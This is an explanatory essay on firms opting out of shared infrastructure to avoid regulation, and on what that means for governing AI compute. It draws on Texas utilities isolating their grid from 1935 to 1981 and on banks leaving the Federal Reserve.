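# Opting out of shared infrastructure to escape oversight, and what it means for governing AI compute

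## What it means to opt out, and why AI compute is thought to be controllable

Governments often regulate an industry through something its firms share, such as a power grid, a central bank's payment system or a telephone network. Some firms respond by staying off it. A Texas electric utility cuts a line at the state border because federal regulators have authority over companies that send power across state lines. A Chinese AI company barred from importing an advanced American chip rents time on one in a foreign data centre, because the export rule mainly covers shipping the chip. Both companies avoid the activity that would bring them under the rule.

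Shared infrastructure here means a network or common service that many firms use and that one firm would find costly to replace alone. Opting out means staying outside it, or leaving it, so that the rules attached to it do not apply. Besides attaching rules to shared infrastructure, a regulator can work through a chokepoint, which is a supplier or service that firms find hard to do without. It can also impose a universal duty, which binds everyone who carries on an activity, whatever infrastructure they use. Income tax is an example of a universal duty, because a worker owes it on wages whether they are paid through a bank or in cash, although cash is easier to hide.

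In AI, the possible chokepoint is compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run their models. Compute governance uses control over chips and data centres to observe, allocate or restrict AI development. Whether it can work depends a good deal on how easily developers can opt out of the infrastructure being controlled.

### When leaving pays

A firm has reason to opt out when

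B > V + K + P

B is the burden of oversight that the firm escapes, such as fees, delays, disclosures and being unable to sell certain products. K is the extra cost of a substitute for the shared service. V is the value of whatever the substitute cannot supply, such as a neighbour's spare power in an emergency. P is the expected penalty, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by its size. A fifth quantity, E, is the cost to other people, which the inequality leaves out because the firm does not need to count it.

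In an invented example, ten AI developers rent chips from one cloud company, and the law requires inspectors to check every large training run there. The inspectors cost $120 million a year, split equally, so each developer pays $12 million. Delay and paperwork cost each developer another $48 million, so B is $60 million. One developer considers building its own data centre, where the law does not apply. This would cost $30 million a year more than renting (K), and the developer would lose the ability to rent extra chips in busy months, worth $15 million (V). Its lawyers estimate a one-in-ten chance that a court will treat the private site as covered and impose a $100 million fine, so P is $10 million. Leaving therefore costs $55 million in total, which is $5 million less than staying, so the developer leaves.

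The nine who stay now split the inspectors' bill and pay $12 million more in total. If the uninspected site also adds $8 million a year in expected harm to the public, E is $20 million, four times what the developer gained.

Each departure also makes leaving more attractive to the developers who remain. Suppose $20 million of the cost of the private data centre is fixed and four developers build one together. Each one's K falls from $30 million to $15 million, and each gains $20 million by leaving. The six who remain pay $20 million apiece for inspection, which raises their B to $68 million. A fifth developer who joined the four would face costs of only $39 million. All ten can therefore end up leaving, even if the rule was nearly enough to stop any one of them from leaving alone.

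A regulator has several ways to keep the first developer in. The developer would stay if quicker inspections saved it $6 million, if a chip supplier charged it $6 million more, or if the chance of a fine rose from 10% to 16%. Under a universal duty, inspectors visit private data centres too, so the developer still bears the burden after it leaves, and B falls almost to zero. However, inspectors then have to find the private data centres.

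The inequality is a way to compare cases, not a forecast. In practice, nobody measures these quantities precisely. Only the firm knows B at all well, and it has a strong incentive to exaggerate B to legislators. A government that leaves a payment network may also care about things that are hard to value in money. The terms can still show how two cases differ, for instance that one firm stayed because substitutes were expensive and another because it feared punishment.

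The older terms for this choice come from the economist Albert Hirschman, who in 1970 divided the responses of dissatisfied customers and members into exit, which is leaving, and voice, which is complaining or lobbying for change. In a later essay, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1980), he conceded that he had taken the costlessness of exit "too much for granted". His correction concerned firms that buy a specialised input from one of a few possible suppliers. Such a firm has often spent time and money teaching its supplier what it needs and would have to do so again elsewhere, so it has more reason to stay and argue. K and V measure the same obstacle. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats exit as a costly decision that an organisation's leaders can prevent by changing policy, and voice as a way for members to get a share of the surplus that everyone keeps when nobody leaves. In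 the invented example, that surplus includes the $20 million of E, so a regulator might sensibly make concessions to a developer that credibly threatens to leave. This also gives developers an interest in making such threats.

Hirschman's customers leave because the product has got worse, whereas a firm that opts out may like the service and object only to its rules. The economics of clubs fits that case better. A club is a voluntary group that shares something from which it can exclude outsiders. Fraser and Hollander (1990), in *On Membership in Clubs*, give the telephone system as an example. They criticize earlier models for letting a planner choose the membership, which could keep the marginal member in the club by coercion. In their own model, people join only if they are better off inside. The opt-out condition applies the same test to leaving. Surprisingly, a higher fee can increase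 membership in their model, because each member then uses the facility less and crowding eases. So a heavier burden need not always drive firms out, at least where the shared service is congested. Fraser and Hollander also assume that a club has no effect on outsiders. The opt-out condition includes E because the cases below do not allow that assumption.

### Avoidance, evasion and other motives

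Avoiding a rule lawfully means arranging matters so that it is never triggered, while evading it means triggering it and hiding the fact. The trade in AI chips has produced both. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, describes a case of avoidance in which the American chip designer Nvidia introduced the H800 and A800 to get round US limits on exports to China. The US government soon extended the limits to cover them. Grey imports of banned chips are evasion, and one expert interviewed for the paper reckoned that any such chips were probably going into private clusters. A public cloud company that openly offered them would risk losing its ability to buy Nvidia's permitted chips, so the penalty for evasion can be large even when no court is involved.

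Firms also stay outside shared systems for reasons unrelated to rules, such as speed or price. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that Meta trained its Llama and Llama 2 models on private clusters. Both models came out before the US government attached AI reporting duties to large computing clusters in October 2023, so escaping those duties cannot have been the motive. In the inequality, K is negative when the private option is cheaper, so a firm will take that option even if B is zero.

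It is hard to tell from outside why a firm opted out, and in several of the cases that follow the parties dispute the motive. Timing is usually the most useful evidence. A firm that built its own system years before the rule, or kept it after the rule lapsed, probably had reasons other than avoiding the rule, while one that moved in the month the rule took effect is more likely to have been avoiding it.

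### Why compute looks controllable

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the standard case for compute governance in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They start from the inputs to an AI model: data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Anyone can copy a published algorithm or dataset at almost no cost, and the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object, and any capacity one person is using is unavailable to everyone else. They argue that four properties make compute a good place to apply rules.

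Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips that draw a great deal of power. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, at 10.2 kilowatts for every eight chips, needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the world had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Owners could still put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and inspectors can't learn anything about the models running in a building from a satellite picture.

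Compute is excludable because a developer must either possess chips or rent them, and whoever possesses them can refuse a job or even unplug the network cable. It is also quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and rate their speed. Finally, only a few firms design and make the most advanced chips. At the time of writing, Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the design market for data-centre graphics chips at over 90%. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

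These properties map fairly directly onto the opt-out condition. Detectability raises P, concentrated supply raises K, and a measurable quantity lets legislators define a trigger. The comparison with a power grid is weaker for V. A utility that leaves the grid loses its neighbours' spare power, and a telephone cut off from the network is useless, but a chip in a private data centre computes as well as the same chip in a public cloud. Its owner gives up little besides some flexibility, so keeping a developer in depends almost entirely on K and P.

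K may not stay high. Sastry and colleagues point out that each year developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of performance and a dollar buys more operations. Better methods of splitting a training run across sites could also make it possible to use smaller, less conspicuous data centres. They reply that the compute needed for the best models keeps growing, so the leading developers remain few and visible. That is a good answer for overseeing those developers, but it helps much less with a particular dangerous ability, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance keeps falling. They also concede that specialised models, trained on good data for one task, can be very capable with far less compute.

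According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, meters built into chips to count their operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely. He argues that the concentration of chip manufacturing, which would make it possible to require such meters, may not last much longer than that.

### Rating a chip

To limit chips by performance, the United States uses a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. The term is attached to the chip entry in the US export-control list, an entry that the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote. A chip's TPP is the maximum number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. AI chips typically do about twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long,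 so without the multiplication, a chip's rating would depend on which number format its maker chose to quote.

Nvidia's H100 illustrates how total processing performance (TPP) is calculated. According to the web note *peak FLOPS*, the chip has 528 specialised arithmetic units, called tensor cores, each of which performs 1,024 operations on 16-bit numbers per tick of the clock. At 1.83 billion ticks a second, that is about 989 trillion operations a second. Multiplying 989 by 16, the number of bits, gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The later H200 uses the same processor with more and faster memory, and Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a vendor's analysis of the export rules, lists its TPP as 15,832.

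NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H200 at 16 bits. That figure assumes structured sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips certain multiplications by zero, but the export measure, TPP, leaves out the gain from sparsity. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case licences for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000, subject to a limit on memory bandwidth and other conditions. The H200's TPP is 15,832, but it would be 31,664, above the threshold, if calculated from the advertised figure. AMD's rival chip, the MI325X, has a TPP of 20,800 by Introl's calculation, about 1% below the threshold.

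### Cloud companies and safety testers

Most developers do not own all the chips they use, so regulators can also act through the companies that provide them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers act as regulatory intermediaries, private firms that carry out part of a regulator's work. Banks already do this when they check customers for money laundering, as do airlines when they verify passengers' identities and refuse boarding. Compute providers would protect models from theft, record how much compute each customer uses, verify what customers report, and cut off those who break the rules. The January 2026 export rule adopts part of this idea by requiring buyers in China to run know-your-customer checks, which establish who a customer is, and to screen out unauthorised parties who would use the chips remotely, over a network, without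 possessing them.

A provider has billing records and basic technical data on how its hardware is running. Heim and colleagues think it could probably use these to tell a large training run from everyday use of a finished model, and to estimate how many operations a customer used. Ansari reports classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. Without access to the customer's code and data, the provider cannot tell what material went into the training or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. A customer can also split a job among several providers so that none of them sees all of it.

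Heim and colleagues warn that unless many countries adopt oversight through compute providers, AI work may move to places with laxer rules. They would also count a company that supplies its own chips as a compute provider, so that it cannot avoid oversight by calling the use internal. Many governments have no provider within their reach. Lehdonvirta and colleagues surveyed six of the largest cloud companies in 2023 and found that they had data-centre regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics chips used for AI. China and the United States had 49 of the 101 regions with such chips.

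The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a universal duty. It places extra obligations on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, whether they rented or owned the chips. But according to Ansari, the EU, the UK and the US all lack an independent technical means of checking the compute figures that developers report.

Safety testing examines the model instead of the hardware. Testers give a model tasks chosen to bring out dangerous abilities or behaviour, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, preferably before its release. An evaluation consortium is a body or set of agreements through which several developers submit models to common tests. The developers share the testers' expertise, but a large developer can hire its own testers, so K is modest. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with developers, not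 under a statute, so P is near zero. Developers stay in such a scheme only while testing is less of a burden than leaving, which limits how much the testers can ask for.

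## 1935–1981: Texas power companies stay inside the state to avoid federal regulation

West Texas Utilities, which served Abilene, San Angelo and the surrounding area, was one of the Texas companies that cut their lines at the state border. On about 26 August 1935, it opened the switches on its connections to an Oklahoma company, which stopped power from flowing between them. Congress had just passed the Federal Power Act, and the part covering electricity companies took effect five days later. In *West Texas Utilities Co. v. Texas Elec. Service* (1979), a federal judge in the Northern District of Texas found that the company had acted solely to avoid the Federal Power Commission, which enforced the Act.

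### A trigger that travels along the wires

The commission had authority over any company with facilities for transmitting electricity, or selling it wholesale to other utilities, in interstate commerce (trade across state lines). It could regulate the company's wholesale and transmission rates, its issues of shares and bonds, and its disposal of certain assets. In some circumstances it could also order the company to connect to another utility. It had none of these powers over a company whose electricity never left its state.

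It is hard to tell whether a company's power has left its state. Power grids run mostly on alternating current, which in the United States goes through 60 cycles a second. Generators joined by alternating-current lines must all run at the same frequency, however far apart they are and whoever owns them, which engineers call synchronous operation. Nobody can send power down a chosen route through such a network without disconnecting all the other routes. Suppose company A connects only to company B, both in Texas, and B also has a line into Oklahoma. Some of A's power may end up in Oklahoma, and A cannot prove otherwise.

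The Public Utility Commission of Texas, the state's regulator, accepted this reasoning in 1977. It found that if one connected company enters interstate commerce, all of them do (order in State of Texas, *Appendix to Brief in Opposition*, 1979). To be sure of staying out of interstate commerce, a company had to keep an open switch between itself and every utility that operated across a state line, including any in Texas.

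AI compute has no equivalent to this. A private data centre is not training a regulated model just because it is connected by cable to a building that is. If legislators wanted a rule for one AI developer to cover its partners too, they would have to write that into the rule.

### Connecticut and New Jersey

The historian Julie Cohn (2022) notes in *Connecting Past and Future* that companies in other states also tried to avoid federal regulation. Two days before the Act took effect, Connecticut Light & Power cut all its connections to companies in other states. But it kept supplying one small wholesaler that sent power to Fishers Island, which is near Connecticut but belongs to New York. The dispute over whether this brought the company under the Act reached the Supreme Court, which sent the case back to the commission in 1945. According to Cohn, the company escaped regulation because it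 had made the wholesaler stop supplying the island.

In 1943 the Supreme Court held that Jersey Central Power & Light was subject to federal regulation because it was linked to another utility that periodically sent power to Staten Island, in New York. So a company that wanted to avoid federal regulation had to control what its neighbours and customers did with its power, as well as what it did itself.

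The courts did not object to the motive. In 1942, in a case about the Hartford Electric Light Company, a federal appeals court wrote that an effort to avoid the commission's regulation was "not unlawful, is indeed not immoral", even if it failed. The Texas judge quoted the passage in 1979. In the terms used earlier, this was avoidance, and the companies did not have to hide it.

### Houston Lighting & Power leaves, returns and leaves again

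In the 1920s, Houston Lighting & Power connected its network to that of Gulf States Utilities, which stretched from south-east Texas across Louisiana. The Houston company then belonged to Electric Bond and Share, a holding company with subsidiaries in 27 states. The Public Utility Holding Company Act, which Congress passed together with the Federal Power Act and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforced, required such groups to simplify and either sell their scattered holdings or connect them into a single system. A 1931 map showed the Houston company's link to Gulf States, but the map in its 1940 annual report showed no links. Electric Bond and Share dissolved, and the Houston company became independent in 1943.

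In 1942 the Federal Power Commission allowed utilities to join interstate links to supply war industries without becoming subject to federal regulation. It also ordered several Texas companies to connect, including Houston Lighting & Power, which had reconnected to Gulf States by 1943. After the war the Texas companies stopped using their interstate links, though many kept the equipment for emergencies. In its 1948 annual report, Houston Lighting & Power told shareholders that it operated only within Texas, sold no power in interstate commerce and was not subject to the Federal Power Act.

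The company connected when the commission lifted the burden (B) and left when the burden came back, which is nearly a natural experiment. But the commission had also ordered the company to connect, and the end of the war removed much of the need for extra power. There was also an engineering problem. The district court found that running in step with other states between 1942 and 1945 had caused numerous failures, some of which began as far away as Alabama, and that the companies tolerated this only because of the war.

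### What regulation cost

Utah Power & Light, which accepted federal regulation, provides a rare measure of what that regulation cost a utility. In 1962 it asked Utah's regulator for a general rate increase and got one after extensive hearings. It then had to file the same rates with the Federal Power Commission. According to its president, the federal review took two years and one month, cost the company $100,000 in lost revenue and $64,000 in expenses (about $79,000 a year in total), and ended with the rates the state had already approved.

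Most of the figure was not a loss to Utah as a whole, because customers kept the $100,000 that the company failed to collect. The president was speaking at Senate hearings in 1965 on a bill to exempt certain utilities from the commission, so he had good reason to pick a bad case. Still, a duplicate review that changes nothing is a real burden, and Texas companies had an actual example of one.

Rate reviews were less of a threat to a Texas company than to Utah Power & Light. In the case the district court decided in 1979, the president of Houston Lighting & Power testified that his company had one wholesale customer and did not want any more. An order to connect was a greater threat than rate reviews. The Texas commission estimated in 1977 that the new lines needed to run the Texas network in step with the Southwest Power Pool, its neighbour to the north and east, could cost $1 billion or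 more. The commission noted that once a company was in interstate commerce, some outside authority might order the connection whatever it cost.

Texas Electric Service, which supplied Fort Worth, tested the safety switches between the Texas network and Oklahoma partly to protect the validity of its shares and bonds. If the company had come under federal authority without noticing, investors would presumably have wondered whether securities it issued without federal approval were valid.

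### The outsiders build their own network

The Texas companies were able to stay out partly because they were connected to one another. They began connecting in 1924, formed a northern and a southern pool during the war, and joined the two in 1967 as the Texas Interconnected System. By May 1976 the system had 282 generators running in step, and if one failed, the others automatically raised their output. Its peak load was about 30,000 megawatts, a tenth of that on the network covering most of the country east of the Rocky Mountains. The district court thought the system was big enough to capture all the economies of scale. Sharing a substitute lowered K for each company, as it did for the AI developers in the invented example.

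The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) came out of a different attempt to keep federal regulators away. After a power failure blacked out much of the Northeast in November 1965, Congress considered giving the federal government control over the reliability of the grid. The power companies resisted, and in 1968 they set up a national council to write voluntary standards. The Texas Interconnected System was one of its 12 original signatories. In 1970 the Texas companies, together with city-owned utilities, rural cooperatives and state agencies, founded ERCOT to coordinate how they planned and ran their systems. Its members agreed to serve only the Texas market. ERCOT was only an advisory body until 1981, when the utilities put it in charge of operating the network. Its grid now covers 213 of the state's 254 counties, according to the Texas House Research Organization.

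One company's line to Oklahoma could bring all the connected Texas companies under federal regulation, so they policed one another. West Texas Utilities was the weak point because its northern division was synchronized with Oklahoma and its southern division with Texas. Only open switches kept the two apart. Its contract with Texas Electric Service required either company to give notice before it started trading power across state lines, so that the other could disconnect first. Texas Electric Service tested the switches every year, which made the lights flicker for some of West Texas Utilities' customers. The judge calculated that these tests would take 240 years to add up to a one-minute interruption. The companies also flew along the Red River, on the Oklahoma border, to guard against accidental flows of power.

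### The Midnight Connection

The two laws of 1935 created a conflict for Central and South West Corporation, the holding company that owned West Texas Utilities, Central Power and Light in south Texas, and two utilities operating in Oklahoma, Arkansas, Louisiana and east Texas. The holding company law let it keep all four only if they formed one integrated system, which meant sending power across state lines and so coming under federal regulation through the Federal Power Act. The company avoided the choice for about 30 years. In the 1940s, when wartime links still joined the subsidiaries, the SEC accepted that they were a single system. The two Texas companies then withdrew into the Texas network, and nobody objected.

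In 1974, city-owned utilities and cooperatives in Oklahoma argued that Central and South West's Oklahoma subsidiary, which sold them power at high prices, could supply them more cheaply by importing from Texas. They told the SEC that Central and South West should lose its status as a holding company if its subsidiaries did not share power continuously. Losing that status would have forced it to sell some of the subsidiaries.

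The group commissioned a study of its options. It could connect its Texas subsidiaries to Oklahoma and take them out of the Texas network, and the other Texas companies did not oppose this. It preferred to connect all four subsidiaries and also keep its Texas links, which would have put every company in the network into interstate commerce. The study's engineer admitted in court that this plan would save only 1.1% to 1.6% more than the other over 20 years, before counting what it would cost the other companies. Up to 70% of the power the group moved between its subsidiaries would have travelled over other companies' lines, and the group had not offered to pay for this. Its chairman told the other companies that if they did not cooperate, the group would force the connection on them.

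On 3 May 1976 the two Texas subsidiaries sued Houston Lighting & Power and Texas Electric Service, alleging an illegal conspiracy to keep power inside the state. Around midnight West Texas Utilities connected a 69,000-volt circuit to its Oklahoma sister company, and the Texas network began to supply a few small Oklahoma towns. The timing is probably why the court dates the event to 4 May and the state regulator to 3 May. The line was only a single feed to customers and did not synchronize the two grids, but that was unnecessary because Texas power had crossed the state line. Holman King, then a vice-president of West Texas Utilities, told the Austin radio station KUT that it was a legal strategy to show that interstate service would not affect operations in Texas. KERA News republished KUT's story as *Texas exists on an energy island* (2022).

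West Texas Utilities gave no notice because it feared that the other companies would disconnect, and they did so as soon as they found out. The Public Utility Commission of Texas recorded in *Emergency Hearing on Intrastate and Interstate Service of Texas Interconnected System* that Texas Electric Service and its two sister companies cut their links to every other member of the network except one cooperative. Houston Lighting & Power cut all its links. Central and South West's two companies, the cities of Austin and San Antonio and a river authority remained connected to one another. The Houston and Dallas–Fort Worth companies did not reconnect to each other until 10 May.

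Popular accounts often shorten the episode. The Texas Tribune's *Why does Texas have its own electric grid?* (2011) reports that West Texas Utilities sent power to Oklahoma for a few hours. The state regulator's order of May 1977 describes the line as still serving a few customers a year later. In the regulator's view, the company kept the line in use to block reconnection until the other utilities gave up their contractual right to stay inside Texas. Meanwhile, on 28 August 1976, Central and South West's Texas companies began operating in sync with the Southwest Power Pool. Power swung widely between the systems, which separated at least nine times, and the group stopped the experiment in January 1977.

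The split in the network also hurt customers across the state. The Texas regulator found that while it lasted, service was less reliable, companies kept more generators running in reserve, and they burned more natural gas. On 2 May 1977 it ordered them to restore the network as it had been a year earlier and to disconnect the line into Oklahoma.

After a seven-week trial in the antitrust suit, Judge Robert Porter ruled against Central and South West's companies in January 1979. He reasoned that Congress had let utilities choose whether to operate within one state, so using that choice could not violate antitrust law, even if a group of companies made it together. He also found no conspiracy. His best evidence was that on 4 May the two defendants had disconnected from each other as well as from West Texas Utilities, which they would not have needed to do if they had agreed in advance to stay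 inside the state. He called the midnight wiring malicious and said it served no legitimate business purpose. He also expected electricity customers to end up paying both sides' lawyers.

### Direct-current ties and the 1978 amendments

The winners still had a reason to settle. Houston Lighting & Power and the Dallas–Fort Worth group were building nuclear power stations, which need a federal licence even if their electricity never leaves the state. As part of licensing, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was considering whether the companies' refusal to trade across state lines was consistent with the antitrust laws.

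The companies reached an agreement in September 1980 and settled the cases before both the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which had replaced the Federal Power Commission. They planned two direct-current links to the Southwest Power Pool, one of 200 megawatts near Oklaunion in north Texas and one of 500 megawatts further south. Their combined capacity was a little over 2% of the Texas network's peak load. The settlement also required the Dallas–Fort Worth group to open its transmission lines further to other Texas power systems. In a later review, NRC staff reported that the northern link was finished and that Central and South West's companies were trading power over it.

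A direct-current link converts alternating current into direct current at one end and back again at the other. The two grids do not have to run in step, and operators can decide how much power crosses. This dealt with the swings of 1976 but did not obviously solve the legal problem, because power that passes through a converter on its way from Oklahoma to Texas still crosses a state line, which triggers federal regulation under the 1935 Act.

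The 1978 amendments to the Federal Power Act seem to explain the legal exemption better than the link's technology does. Section 210 allowed the federal commission to order a utility to connect to another, even if it operated within one state, when this served the public interest and would conserve energy or capital, use facilities more efficiently or improve reliability. Section 211 allowed it to order a utility to carry other companies' power. Complying with such an order did not make a utility subject to the commission's jurisdiction for other purposes, so the Texas companies could have a link to Oklahoma without coming under federal regulation, as long as the commission had ordered it under those sections. Central and South West had applied under them, and the commission approved the settlement. Cohn instead attributes the exemption to the technology, writing that the link did not place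 the other Texas companies under federal regulation because exchanges over it are controlled and intermittent.

Richard Cudahy represented Central and South West in the dispute and later became a federal appeals judge. In a footnote, Cudahy (1994) called the 1978 law's wording on carrying other companies' power "perplexing" and blamed it partly on the "Texas imbroglio".

Two earlier orders had already allowed Texas utilities to connect to systems outside the state without coming under federal jurisdiction. The wartime order of 1942 covered alternating-current lines. During a national energy emergency in early 1977, the Federal Power Commission again allowed emergency connections without claiming jurisdiction, and the Texas regulator advised utilities to follow the federal guidelines closely to be sure of staying exempt. In 2014, the developers of Southern Cross, a planned direct-current line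 from east Texas to Mississippi, obtained a federal order that expressly preserved the independence of ERCOT and its members from federal jurisdiction. Their need for the order suggests that using direct current was not enough by itself to protect that independence.

Texas companies could now cross, with permission, the line they could not cross in 1935. This concession probably made opting out more stable, because companies could buy some emergency power from their neighbours without accepting the rest of the burden. That lowered the value they lost by staying out (V).

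### Independence or engineering?

Cudahy and Cohn disagree about why the companies stayed inside Texas. In a 1995 essay, *The Second Battle of the Alamo*, Cudahy wrote that freedom from federal regulation was a cherished goal, especially because Texas had no state regulation of its own until the 1970s. He wrote that the companies were so eager for independence that they "memorialized the policy of isolation into a written agreement". Kim (2021) relied on this essay in *Yes, aversion to federal regulation drove Texas to isolate its power grid*, a fact-check written during the February 2021 blackout. Cohn thinks the story owes a good deal to Texan myth-making, and that the companies made ordinary business decisions about cost and reliability.

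The timing supports Cudahy's account. West Texas Utilities cut its links in the same month that the Act took effect, and the judge found no other reason for it. In 1976 the Houston and Dallas–Fort Worth companies cut themselves off, even from each other, within hours of learning that they might have become subject to federal regulation. Houston Lighting & Power's own 1990 corporate history attributes the company's resistance simply to its desire to avoid the commission.

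Cohn's evidence is mostly about why the companies did not resume interstate connections. Tests of joint operation with Gulf States failed in 1957 and 1968, as did Central and South West's attempt in 1976. An engineer whom Texas Electric Service and its affiliates hired in 1966 advised them to stay as they were, and he testified for the other side at the 1978 trial. Companies near the border, including those serving El Paso, the Panhandle and parts of east Texas, kept their interstate links and accepted federal regulation because trade with their neighbours was worth more to them than avoiding it. Until the late 1970s, nearly all Texas generators burned natural gas at similar cost, so there was little to gain from trading.

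The Federal Power Commission concluded in 1972 that a link to the Southwest Power Pool could bring a net public benefit, but it had not estimated the link's cost. ERCOT's engineers disagreed with that conclusion, and federal staff concluded in 1978 that the link would not measurably improve reliability.

The engineering evidence explains the original choice less well than it seems to. The Texas regulator found that the network could not run in step with its neighbours because nobody had designed it to. Companies that had spent 40 years building a system for use inside one state would find it expensive to join a larger one. The networks separated because of regulation, but by the 1970s the separation had created good engineering reasons to stay separate. This path dependence matters for any attempt to bring an opted-out group back in, because the cost of rejoining can grow for decades after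 the rule that drove the group out has stopped mattering much.

Cohn reports that she could not find the written agreement that Cudahy mentioned. There may never have been a single document. But the Texas regulator found in 1977 that members had used separate contracts or the terms of ERCOT membership to make their connections conditional on staying inside the state. The judge read the contracts as allowing each company to leave after giving notice. Cudahy, who had argued the losing side of the case, was therefore right that the policy was in writing but overstated how firmly it bound the companies.

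The two accounts overlap more than either author allows. Wanting to avoid a two-year rate review or an order to build $1 billion of lines is both a business reason and a wish to keep Washington out. Telling the accounts apart would require a case in which the companies refused to join even though joining was clearly profitable after paying for regulation. Central and South West claimed that its plan was such a case, at least for itself, and estimated its loss from the others' refusal at $2.2 billion over 20 years. The judge was not persuaded, because the plan showed no savings before 1986 and half of the savings fell in the last three years.

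### Federal reliability standards

The Texas companies' exemption from federal regulation is narrower than it once was. In 2005, two years after another large blackout in the Northeast, Congress authorized the mandatory reliability standards that the industry had headed off after the 1965 blackout. It gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission authority over the reliability of the whole high-voltage grid in the 48 contiguous states. The standards apply to everyone who owns, operates or uses the grid, whether or not they trade across state lines, so ERCOT and the Texas companies must meet the same ones as utilities elsewhere. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, the successor to the voluntary council of 1968, develops the standards and monitors compliance under the commission's supervision.

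The state regulator, rather than the federal one, still oversees wholesale prices and markets on the Texas grid. Texas companies already had to follow federal reliability standards when the winter storm of February 2021 came, but those standards had not made the grid any larger, and the companies could import only as much power as a few direct-current ties could carry.

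## 1945–1986: banks leave the Federal Reserve and move dollar deposits abroad

Thousands of American banks stayed outside the Federal Reserve System, the US central bank, which consists of a board in Washington and 12 regional Reserve Banks. When Congress created the system in 1913, it required national banks, which hold a federal charter, to join but let state-chartered banks choose. A national bank could also leave by switching to a state charter, which took some legal work and meant dropping the word "national" from its name.

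### What members paid

The Federal Reserve cleared its member banks' cheques, delivered their coins and notes, and wired their payments, all without charge. It also made short-term loans through its discount window to members that ran low on cash. In return, members had to hold a fraction of their deposits as reserves, either as cash in their vaults or in a Reserve Bank account that paid no interest.

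Suppose a bank has $100 million of deposits, must keep 10% in reserve and could lend at 8%. It holds $10 million idle and gives up $800,000 a year, which is most of its burden of oversight (B). Actual reserve requirements were slightly higher for a bank of this size. Santoni calculated in *The Monetary Control Act, Reserve Taxes and the Stock Prices* (1985) that a member bank with $100 million of checking deposits had to hold $11.48 million and gave up $918,000. He treated this as an upper limit because a bank would keep some cash anyway.

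Inflation raised the burden even when the rules stayed the same. In another of Santoni's examples, two banks each take $100 of deposits, pay 5% on them and lend at 10%. The non-member lends the whole $100 and earns $5. The member lends only $90 and earns $4. If inflation raises both rates by ten percentage points, the non-member still earns $5, but the member earns $3, because it now pays 15% on $100 and receives 20% on $90.

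State reserve rules were usually looser. Thirty states let banks hold at least part of their reserves in assets that earned interest, and 22 had no fine for banks that fell short. Illinois had no reserve requirement at all. A non-member still needed someone to clear its cheques, so it opened an account with a larger bank, known as a correspondent, which was often a member and could pass the cheques on to the Federal Reserve. The non-member paid by leaving money in the account, and nearly every state counted that money towards the non-member's required reserves.

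In *Who Opened Federal Reserve Accounts After the 1980 Monetary Control Act?*, DeCarlo and Rose (2026) quote a banker who met an official of the New York Reserve Bank in 1980 while he was thinking of leaving the Federal Reserve. The official told him that a correspondent bank could do almost everything the Reserve Bank did except lend through the discount window. The banker arranged credit lines with several correspondents instead.

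But correspondents also required deposits in return for their services, so a non-member avoided only part of the $800,000. If its correspondents required $6 million, it would forgo $480,000 a year and save $320,000. The economist Edward Kane and two colleagues tried to measure what correspondents required, using daily figures from about 400 non-member banks in 1974 and 1975. For ordinary checking deposits, correspondents required slightly more than the Federal Reserve did. The Federal Reserve's rule was uniformly burdensome only for savings and time deposits (money left for a fixed term). As Kane (1981) points out in *Changes in the Provision of Correspondent-Banking Services*, those deposits were a growing share of banks' business, so the incentive to leave was growing too.

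### Who left, and why

R. Alton Gilbert, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reported that Federal Reserve members fell from 49.1% to 39.3% of commercial banks between 1945 and 1976, and their share of deposits fell from 86.3% to 73.8%. New banks account for some of this decline, since most chose not to join.

In August 1978 the Federal Reserve's chairman, G. William Miller, told the Senate Banking Committee that over the previous eight years 430 banks had left the Federal Reserve System and 103 had joined (*Federal Reserve Requirements Act of 1978*, 1978). Most of the banks that left were small, but 15 of the 69 that left in 1977 had more than $100 million in deposits, a record number for banks of that size. The decline in membership was fastest in New England, where savings institutions had begun to offer interest-paying accounts that worked like checking accounts, and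 banks had to watch their costs. Member banks' share of deposits there fell from 73% to under 62% in three years.

Miller's staff estimated that membership cost banks more than $650 million a year in total. That was about 9% of members' pre-tax profits, and more than 20% for banks with less than $10 million in deposits. The Federal Reserve was asking Congress for new powers at the time, so it had reason to estimate high.

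The evidence of motive is better here than in the Texas case. *The Cost of Membership in the Federal Reserve System* (Varvel, 1977) reports a survey of 250 banks that left between 1965 and 1974. Almost two-thirds gave reasons involving reserve requirements, and most said their main gain was higher earnings from money they no longer had to keep idle. Departures were also concentrated in states with lenient rules, which fits the banks' answers.

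It is less clear whether leaving made banks more profitable. One study that Varvel cites paired departing banks across the country with similar banks that stayed, and found that those that left made significantly higher profits. A similar study in Texas found that departing banks lent more but earned no more, apparently because the banks that stayed charged higher loan rates and fees. If so, borrowers and depositors in Texas were paying part of the cost of membership.

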